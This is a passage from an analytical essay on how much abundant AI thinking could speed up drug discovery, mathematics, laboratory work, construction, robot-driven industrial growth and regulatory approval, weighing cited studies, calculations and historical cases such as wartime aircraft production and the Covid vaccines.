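These figures may overstate the industry's performance. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a later report by the trade group BIO and its partners, put the average time from phase I to approval at 10.5 years and the chance of success at 7.9%. If trials take that long, instant design would save about 28% of the total time.

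### Predicting a result instead of measuring it

In the scenario Kelly ridiculed, an AI took a few hours to work out how proteins fold. Two days later, it received a parcel of made-to-order proteins that assembled themselves into a tiny machine. In 2020, AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind, achieved much of the first step but nothing like the second.

A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom in a blind test against newly measured structures. DeepMind and its partners later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured in half a century.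 For many purposes, a computation now replaces a long experiment. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, though in a narrow field.

But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already measured and placed in a public archive, so Kelly's point about data still holds. Few other fields have such a large and consistent archive. No comparable collection records what happens when thousands of different drugs block thousands of different proteins in living people.

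The predictions also contain errors. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared them with experimental data and found that even some of the most confident ones were wrong in places. Their paper's title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, a task in the first row of the table. It gives little indication of whether blocking that protein will help a patient, which is where most of the failures occur.

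### Choosing what to test

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, even though chemists learned to make and test molecules vastly faster. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) offers an explanation based on predictive validity, which is how closely results in laboratory tests or animals match what later happens in patients.

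A simplified calculation shows why validity matters so much. Suppose a laboratory scores N candidate drugs and picks the best scorer. Let ρ be the correlation between a drug's score and its real effect in patients. If scores and effects both follow a bell curve, the expected effect of the chosen drug is

$$Q = \rho \times m(N)$$

where Q is in standard deviations above the average candidate, and m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. The value of m grows very slowly, from 3.24 for 1,000 draws to 3.85 for 10,000.

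With ρ at 0.5, testing 1,000 candidates gives a Q of 1.62, and testing 10,000 gives 1.93. Testing 1,000 with ρ at 0.6 gives 1.94, so a small improvement in the test raises Q about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley find that when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates a laboratory screens.

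This is encouraging for AI if thinking can improve ρ. An AI could notice, for example, that drugs that pass a standard mouse test have repeatedly failed in people, or it could combine human genetic data with several weak tests. If it only proposes more molecules for the same mouse test, the gain will be small. Checking whether a new test predicts human results also requires data from humans. Those data take longest to collect for ageing, which plays out over decades. Amodei therefore thinks the most important advance there might be a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let researchers see quickly whether a treatment works.

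### AI-designed drugs in patients

Human trials give some evidence on whether AI has improved the odds that a drug succeeds. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted molecules from biotechnology companies that rely heavily on AI. They found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase I and 4 of 10 in phase II.

If those rates held and the later stages stayed as in the table, about 22 of every 100 drugs entering human trials would reach patients instead of 12. But most of the improvement comes from phase I, so AI may only be helping chemists design safer molecules. The 40% success rate in phase II is based on ten drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. That range is too wide to show whether AI chooses better diseases and targets than people do.

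Rentosertib has one of the clearest claims to be an AI-designed drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three doses. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo.

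That is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the 95% intervals for the two results overlap. The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico designed the drug quickly, but doctors will need a larger and longer trial to learn whether it slows the disease, and that is the slowest part of the process.

Recursion, another company that uses AI to find treatments, chose an existing compound, REC-994, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after software had analysed images of treated cells. Early brain scans from a phase II trial looked encouraging, but Recursion stopped development in May 2025 because longer follow-up didn't confirm the trend.

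Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has gone further. Nimbus and Schrödinger found it with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning, and in December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced success in two phase III trials. But zasocitinib blocks a protein that scientists already knew was important in psoriasis, so it is good evidence that computation can design an excellent molecule for a known target and weaker evidence that it can choose new targets.

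### Trials that need fewer patients

Thinking could also make human trials smaller by finding stronger drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they measure drugs that barely work. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations between a treatment and a placebo. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 therefore needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs about 25.

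Better planning can speed up a trial even if the drug is no stronger. RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid treatments, compared several drugs with one shared group of patients who received the usual care. Testing five drugs this way takes six groups, whereas five separate trials would take ten. The organisers also kept the paperwork short and recruited in ordinary hospitals. Within about three months of enrolling its first patient, RECOVERY had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those given usual care alone.

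People designed RECOVERY without AI, and its design saved so much time that an AI that could plan every trial as well would be valuable. But RECOVERY also had many patients and an outcome that was clear within a month. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia could use a shared comparison group and recruit faster, but its doctors would still have to wait years to see who developed dementia. Amodei estimates that a very effective drug would take at least roughly a year from start to finish, citing the Covid vaccines. He hopes that better laboratory models will reduce the number of attempts.

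### Laboratories run by machines

AI could save more time by running experiments itself, day and night. In the A-Lab at Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the results with X-rays. Software identifies the product and, if the recipe failed, proposes another. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

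Other scientists soon disputed this. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. They think about two-thirds of the supposed successes were known compounds. The predictions had assumed that the different atoms would be neatly ordered, but in the real materials they were probably mixed. The robots had made the samples, but the software had identified them incorrectly, so running the furnaces faster would only have produced more doubtful claims.

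GNoME, a DeepMind system, proposes new crystals by computation. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) lists 381,000 that should be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A crystal can be stable in theory even if no one can make it or has a use for it.

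The best-known figure for AI's effect on a working materials laboratory comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), which claimed that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

A result from biology is more convincing, though narrower. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a mixture extracted from cells. Over six rounds it tried more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients and cut the protein's cost by about 40% compared with the best earlier method. This fits Amodei's argument, because thousands of tests ran in parallel and the AI needed only a few rounds in sequence.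 But these reactions finish within hours, and success was easy to measure. The companies tested only one protein, and people still prepared the supplies and monitored the machines.

Most laboratories still depend on people to do the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to run experiments under AI direction, and a randomised trial has tested a modest version of this. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks over eight weeks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

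This suggests that written advice did not replace hands-on practice in the lab. The models date from mid-2025, though, and better ones might give more useful help, especially if they could watch people work. The trial's participants were beginners, and technicians who already have the manual skill might gain more from an AI that plans the experiments.

### Mathematics, which needs no laboratory

Mathematicians can test ideas by reasoning alone, so their field shows what abundant thinking can do when it doesn't have to wait for physical experiments. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. One manuscript excludes a strip of fixed width from the region where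 the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, can equal zero. Nobody had done this before.

The thinking behind these results was cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results for around 9% of them. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the full cost per result is about eleven times as high, which is still less than most research projects cost.

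OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. These 17 are only 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with problems is probably higher, since these were found almost immediately.

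About 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156, came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported 42% at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the majority of results, which have no Lean proof.

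After a Lean check, people must still confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. For the zeta function this is fairly easy, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the computer check. But on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the coded statements in the collection matched the original problems. The 42% therefore refers to proofs that a computer has checked, whether or not mathematicians have read and accepted them.

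In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but with a different argument from the paper's, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

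The second result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists compared the statement in Lean with the original question and accepted the result fifteen days after the announcement, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Lean code was about a million lines long, far more than they could have read in that time. The physicists do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

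Even the company that produces a proof can overlook some of what it proves. On 24 November OpenAI published a paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout computing. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one intermediate step appeared to settle a different question, open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned this, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, and the result still awaits independent confirmation.

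Mathematics suggests that a shortage of thinking can hold back a whole field. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would probably have finished the proof by the 1990s. But besides needing no laboratories, mathematics differs from biology because computers can check many of its answers exactly, which makes it easier to train AI to do mathematics. Some of the gap between the two fields may therefore close as AI learns to handle problems whose answers are harder to score.

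The practical value of the mathematics will take longer to appear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications of the October results but had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. One November result may be closer to use. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used in mobile phones and medical scanners. For n data points, the number of steps grows in proportion to n√(log n) instead of n log n. With a billion points, that could cut the computing time to about a fifth, if each step takes no longer than in the old method. Engineers will have to build it and time it on real hardware to find out.

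## Building power plants, factories and robots

A faster algorithm can run on existing computers, but a new power station needs concrete, cables, a turbine and hundreds of people to build it. No country can expand its stock of power stations very quickly.

A country's stock of buildings and equipment grows slowly, partly because much of each year's investment only replaces what wears out. Suppose the stock is worth two and a half times annual output, and the country invests 20% of that output. The investment equals 8% of the stock. If 5% of the stock wears out every year, the net addition is 3%, and the stock takes about 23 years to double.

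Building machines also requires other machines. A company that wants to make more gas turbines needs more furnaces and machine tools, whose makers may have full order books too. It also needs skilled workers, who take years to train. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice.

The wait for a machine can be much longer than the time it takes to make one. Suppose a factory finishes 100 turbines a year, spends a year on each, and has 400 orders it hasn't started. A new customer would wait five years. If the factory built each turbine six months faster but still finished only 100 a year, the wait would be four and a half years. Adding a second factory of the same size, with no change in building time, would cut the wait to three years.

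### Fifty years of construction productivity

American construction workers have become less productive since 1970, according to official data. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. *Five Decades of Decline* (Yeh, 2025) puts the fall at more than 30%. Manufacturing workers, by contrast, became more than nine times as productive between 1950 and 2020.

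The statistics may understate construction productivity. To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending on construction by a price index. From 1970 that index rose by about 5.5% a year, compared with 3.4% for prices in the whole economy. If the index missed improvements such as better insulation, it would overstate inflation and therefore understate real output.

Goolsbee and Syverson therefore measured productivity by counting houses. Firms building single-family homes completed 2.63 a year per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses became larger over that period, but the floor area built per employee rose by only about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. Yeh cites a separate study by Garcia and Molloy, who estimate that unmeasured improvements in quality hid at most half a percentage point of growth a year. With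 that correction, construction productivity is roughly flat instead of falling.

A lack of equipment doesn't explain the stagnation either. The industry's capital stock has grown 7.8-fold since 1950, slightly more than the whole economy's. Wages, the price of materials and profit margins rose too little to account for the higher price of buildings.

The national accounts record no software or research capital in construction before 1970. Goolsbee and Syverson find that builders then accumulated it faster than the economy as a whole, yet became less productive. Computers made structural calculations and drawings much cheaper over those decades, but crews did not build houses any faster.

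In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2026), D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues blame local land-use rules. Homes built per worker hardly changed from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then plummeted. They argue that the rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small, and small firms have less reason to invest in better methods. A machine that costs $1 million and saves $5,000 a house pays for itself after 200 houses, more than a firm that builds ten a year will complete in the machine's lifetime. Assuming half of the observed link between firm size and productivity is causal, American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing. Conversable Economist's *Why is productivity falling in the US construction sector* (2025) adds that many cities have run out of nearly empty land for building at scale.

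The boom before 1970 is good evidence that construction need not stagnate. But American rules can't fully explain why it has stagnated since. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity in 29 mostly rich countries grew by 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for those economies overall. It fell in 16 of them. If planning rules are the main cause, cheaper designs will do little until the rules change. AI that can adapt a plan or direct a machine on the spot might help a lot if the main cause is instead that every site is different.

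Construction makes up only about 4% of American GDP, so its weak productivity has done limited harm to the economy. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that if construction productivity had grown by 1% a year since 1970 instead of falling by 1%, the whole economy would now be about 10% more productive. The harm would be greater if other industries sped up and needed many more buildings.

### What money can hurry

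The companies that build data centres for AI have far more money than most of the construction industry's customers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has tracked their progress with satellite images. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and it expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas.

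The money has sped up construction. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in eighteen months. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days. It saved time by moving into an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines, because the grid could not supply enough power soon enough.

Other things have been harder to hurry, quite apart from permits and the queue to connect to the grid. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, lists some of the waits:

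| Equipment | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1–2 years |
| Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |

The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Building new transmission lines takes four to eight years in advanced economies, the IEA reported in 2025. Data-centre developers can attract electricians from other jobs by paying more, but the total number of electricians grows slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 9% rise over the ten years to 2034.

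Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are mostly making small expansions to existing factories instead of building new ones. A turbine factory takes many years to earn back its cost, and orders collapsed after the last American rush to build gas-fired power stations, around 2000. Part of the wait for turbines is therefore due to doubt about whether the AI boom will last, and manufacturers would expand faster if their orders were guaranteed.

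In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double what they use now. A year later, after the surge in spending, it raised the figure to only 950. Electricity use by AI data centres grew by 50% in 2025, but the agency expects growth to slow to about 25% a year, which would triple their use by 2030. It says growth could be faster after 2030, once manufacturers of chips and energy equipment have expanded.

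Developers can partly replace grid power by generating electricity on site. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 gigawatts of proposed or active projects to burn gas at American data centres. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Only around a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building, and the International Energy Agency expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. On-site power also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. But energy accounts for only about 20% of investment related to data centres, so an owner may be willing to pay extra for power that lets the other 80% start earning.

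Data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in the world's electricity demand up to 2030. This small share makes it easier for technology companies to get turbines sooner by outbidding electricity utilities, which then wait longer. If every industry tried to expand at once, there would be far fewer buyers to outbid.

### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought think very capable AI would overcome these limits. In *The industrial explosion*, they describe three stages in which it would expand physical production.

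In the first stage, AI directs human workers. An inexperienced builder might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI watches the work and explains each step. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

Human workers would find it hard to increase physical output tenfold. If AI took over office work and everyone it displaced moved to physical jobs, the physical workforce would roughly double, but each worker would still have to produce five times as much. American manufacturing took about fifty years to raise output per worker that much. Some of the increase could come quickly from running machines for longer, since a factory with one eight-hour shift on weekdays uses them for only 40 of the week's 168 hours. But new builders would have to learn manual skills, and in the randomised biology trial, AI advice did not help beginners complete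 the core laboratory tasks.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, the robots and factories could make a copy of themselves about once a year.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from American government data. Input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the industries must also make, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. Its output would double roughly every year, or in "well under two years" allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people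 instead of new machinery, it would double every 20 months.

The calculation assumes that AI can do all the work people do, including operating machines, but that nothing new is invented. According to Binder, cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would make little difference.

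Binder accepts that machines might not manage every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that every displaced worker could learn the remaining task. If that task were connecting high-voltage equipment and only a quarter of them could learn it, labour would run short before production had grown sixfold.

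Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's simulation, the economy starts with few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them, so total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The current five-year wait for turbines makes the first doubling look ambitious but not absurd, since China doubled its electricity output in about six years after 2000 without robots to build the power stations.

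*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes robots that help to build robots from a robot industry that can sustain itself. At first, robots exist only because human-run factories keep making them. Later they help to build more robots, but contribute less than the human-run system does. Even once robots can sustain their own numbers, shortages could make the total level off. The total keeps growing only if robot production can expand without running into such limits.

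Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for physical production that doubles every week in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Bacteria show that tiny things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't make other products such as turbines. Weekly doubling also could not last long, because a year of it would multiply production by more than four quadrillion.

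### Moravec's paradox and robots in 2026

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was much easier to get a computer to play good draughts than to give it the eyesight and coordination of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. We find walking easy because our brains do the difficult part without our noticing.

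AI developers have also had much less data on physical work than on language. The internet contains trillions of words but few records of how hard a plumber pushes on a stuck pipe. A robot's mistakes, such as dropping a pane of glass, can also be harder to fix than a typing mistake. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time.

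Binder replies that the machinery is already good enough and has lacked only a competent controller. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees can farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers. These examples show that fairly simple hardware can do skilled work, but not that it can do so cheaply. As Binder notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

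In August 2026 Binder reported that the latest robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But most factory robots are arms that repeat programmed movements. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number would double in eight years. Companies installed 542,000 robots in 2024, hardly more than in 2021.

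Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments at about 13,000 in 2025. In one of the longer trials in a working factory, a robot made by the American company Figure spent about eleven months loading metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure said the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. This was production work, but it was one repetitive job in a place that engineers had prepared for that job.

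Robots are already cheap enough to be attractive if they can do the work. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. On the same assumptions, a $100,000 robot would take about 20 weeks. But if the $30,000 robot worked at a third of a person's speed for 40 hours a week, it would take 75 weeks, before counting repairs or anyone's time to supervise it. The main uncertainty is therefore how much useful work a robot does in an hour.

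### How fast machines could multiply

Suppose robots do become capable enough for machines to do everything. Output would then grow as fast as the stock of machines, because a shortage of workers could no longer leave any of them idle. The growth rate would be

$$g = \frac{s}{v} - \delta$$

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, v is the capital-output ratio (the value of machines and buildings divided by annual output), and δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year. The table assumes that 5% wears out.

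| Share of output invested | Growth if v = 2.5 | Growth if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 15% |
| 60% | 19% | 55% |
| 100% | 35% | 95% |

With v at 2.5, investing 20% of output gives the same 3% growth as before. But a rich country today could not reach 19% growth just by investing 60%, because it would soon have more machines than people to run them. China came closer than most in the 2000s, when it invested roughly 40% of its output and grew by about 10% a year, near the 11% that the formula gives. Labour was less of a limit there because many millions of rural workers could still move to factories and building sites.

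Saving more can't produce annual doubling by itself. With v at 2.5, even an economy that invested all its output would take more than two years to double. To double every year while investing 60%, it would need a v of about 0.57, meaning machines that produced over four times as much for their cost. Binder's figure of 20 months with half the output reinvested implies a v of about 1. That economy makes mostly machinery, materials and energy, so it doesn't need the houses and shops that make up much of a rich country's capital. Anyone challenging Binder's growth rate should therefore look closely at how much equipment and building each unit of output needs.

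Lead times reduce growth further, because a factory produces nothing until it is finished. With v at 2.5 and 60% invested, a two-year delay between paying for equipment and using it would lower growth from 19% to about 14%. A five-year delay, like the present wait for turbines, would lower it to about 10%. The same delay slows a faster-growing economy proportionally more. An economy that could double every year without delays would take about a year and a half to double with a one-year delay.

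Growth would speed up if machines became more productive as more of them were built. In *Data-Driven Automation*, a larger economy produces more data for training AI, and this feedback makes growth explosive. But the effect could be small at first. If each doubling of output made machines 10% more productive, an economy growing at 19% would speed up to 21% after the first doubling and 24% after the second.

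### Lessons from wartime production

Governments have occasionally tried to expand industry as fast as they could. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 95,000 in 1944, which averages out to nearly doubling every year. Production more than tripled in 1941 but rose by only about 12% in 1944, when the government was already cutting some orders and spare workers were scarce.

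The whole economy grew much more slowly, by about 75% in those four years, or 15% a year. It also started with unusual slack, as roughly one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940. Aircraft production could grow so fast because it started small and could take people and materials from other industries. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and turned to weapons, and by 1944 about two-fifths of national output went to the war.

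New factories took time to build and bring to full output even during the Second World War. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942 and did not reach one an hour until 1944. Machine tools were a bottleneck until their makers raised output roughly sixfold between 1939 and 1942. The government paid for most of the new war plants and promised to buy what they made, so manufacturers did not have to worry about what would happen when the boom ended, as turbine makers do now.

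The war supports Binder's expectation that a small robot industry could grow very fast while total production took several years to double. It casts some doubt on Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, because even a government with emergency powers and a large pool of unemployed workers fell far short of a tenfold rise in total output. It can't show whether the second stage would work, because the United States ran short of workers in 1944, and an economy that could build robots to do the work would not. But people would still have to build most of the first robot factories, so early growth would probably be nearer to the wartime 15% than to a doubling.

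## Regulation and permission

Anyone building those robot factories in peacetime will also need planning permission, environmental permits and a grid connection. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that obstacles like these hold back four of the largest industries, and that computers did little to remove them.

Local land-use policy is the biggest reason housing is expensive in large cities. Developers of wind farms, pipelines and transmission lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. American law had banned supersonic flight over land for fifty years, so a better aircraft design would not have helped. Dourado cites a report that the cost of clinical trials rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he blames most of the rise on dysfunction in the health industry. The only industry he was sure AI would disrupt was media, which needs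 no environmental permits but makes up only about 2% of the world economy.

Dourado wrote before AI could handle long programming jobs, and his list of one industry now looks too short. But his point about permission doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Suppose his four industries make up 40% of spending and never improve, while everything else becomes twice as productive. With σ at 0.5, output would rise by 43%. If everything else became free, output would level off at 2.5 times its starting level. His conclusion that stagnation would continue is therefore too strong, unless AI also does little to raise productivity in the other 60%.

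### What AI can and cannot shorten

Rules slow projects down in several ways, and cheap cognition helps with some much more than others.

| What the rule requires | Example | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | An application to sell a new drug | Write and check them much faster |
| Time | Weeks in which the public may comment on a plan | Nothing, unless officials change the rule |
| Evidence | A count of nesting birds, or a year of patients' results | Plan a better study, or predict the result well enough that officials ask for less |
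| Consent | A landowner's agreement to a power line | Help to draft a better offer |

Most permits involve several steps. Suppose one takes 24 months, with ten for writing and reading documents, six for a wildlife survey, three for public comment and five for negotiations with neighbours. If these steps happen one after another and AI cuts the ten months to one, the permit takes 15 months. AI saves less time if the applicant was already writing most of the documents during the survey.

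### Drug approval

A new drug typically takes thirteen and a half years to reach patients, including a year and a half of regulatory review. Instant review would therefore shorten that time by 11%.

The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of application, or eight months for those it gives priority. In 2025 it gave its staff an AI tool that summarises reports of side effects, and it offered selected companies a decision in one to two months. Cutting a one-year review to two months would shorten the whole process of developing and approving a drug by about 6%.

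Drug rules have a larger effect through the evidence regulators demand than through the review itself, because clinical trials take far longer. Not all of that time is regulatory delay, since doctors and insurers would want to know whether a drug worked even if the law let companies sell it untested. Dourado's complaint about costs gives some reason for hope, because removing dysfunction would make trials cheaper without weakening the evidence.

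### The Covid vaccines

Governments relaxed these limits in 2020. The FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the fastest before it, had taken about four years.

Design took very little of the time. Moderna, which made a similar vaccine, settled on its design within days of seeing the sequence, so instant thinking could have saved a few days at most. But the design relied on years of earlier research into related viruses, and AI might have sped up that research.

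The companies and regulators saved time mainly by overlapping steps that usually follow one another. Pfizer began its main trial in July, while it was still following the volunteers from its first trial. The American government paid several companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators read data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

Other steps became shorter. Pfizer recruited more than 43,000 people in under four months. The FDA decided on emergency use in three weeks and accepted about two months of safety follow-up after the second dose for the typical volunteer. Full approval, which required longer follow-up, came in August 2021.

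Some waiting remained because volunteers needed three weeks between doses and then time to build immunity. Enough of them then had to catch Covid to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer's main result rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. If 0.5% of people on a placebo fall ill each month, a trial with 16,000 of them needs two months to reach 160 cases. Doubling the size of the trial cuts this to one month but doesn't shorten the safety follow-up. Researchers could have got an answer sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but the first such Covid study, in Britain, did not infect anyone until March 2021.

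Even a very large trial can miss a rare harm. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly one person in 50,000 to 100,000. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have had at best a one-in-three chance of including even one case. Doctors recognised the disorder only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

Overlapping the stages was also expensive, because it meant paying for factories before the trials were over. If about 12 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach patients, a company that prepared a factory for each one at the start would pay for about eight factories for every drug it could sell. Governments accepted that waste in a pandemic and could do so for other diseases. AI would lower the cost if it got better at predicting which drugs would succeed.

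### Environmental review

American federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve or fund it. The most detailed study is an environmental impact statement, which typically runs to hundreds of pages. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020), a White House office, examined 1,276 of these statements from 2010 to 2018. The median time from the first public notice to the final decision was three and a half years, and the average was four and a half because some took much longer.

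Reviews have since become faster. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024. That figure excludes the time between the final statement and the decision, so comparing it with the earlier three and a half years would exaggerate the improvement. Measured the same way, the median fell by 28% from 2020 to 2024, which implies a 2020 median of about 3.1 years. Agencies made this improvement before AI could have helped them much.

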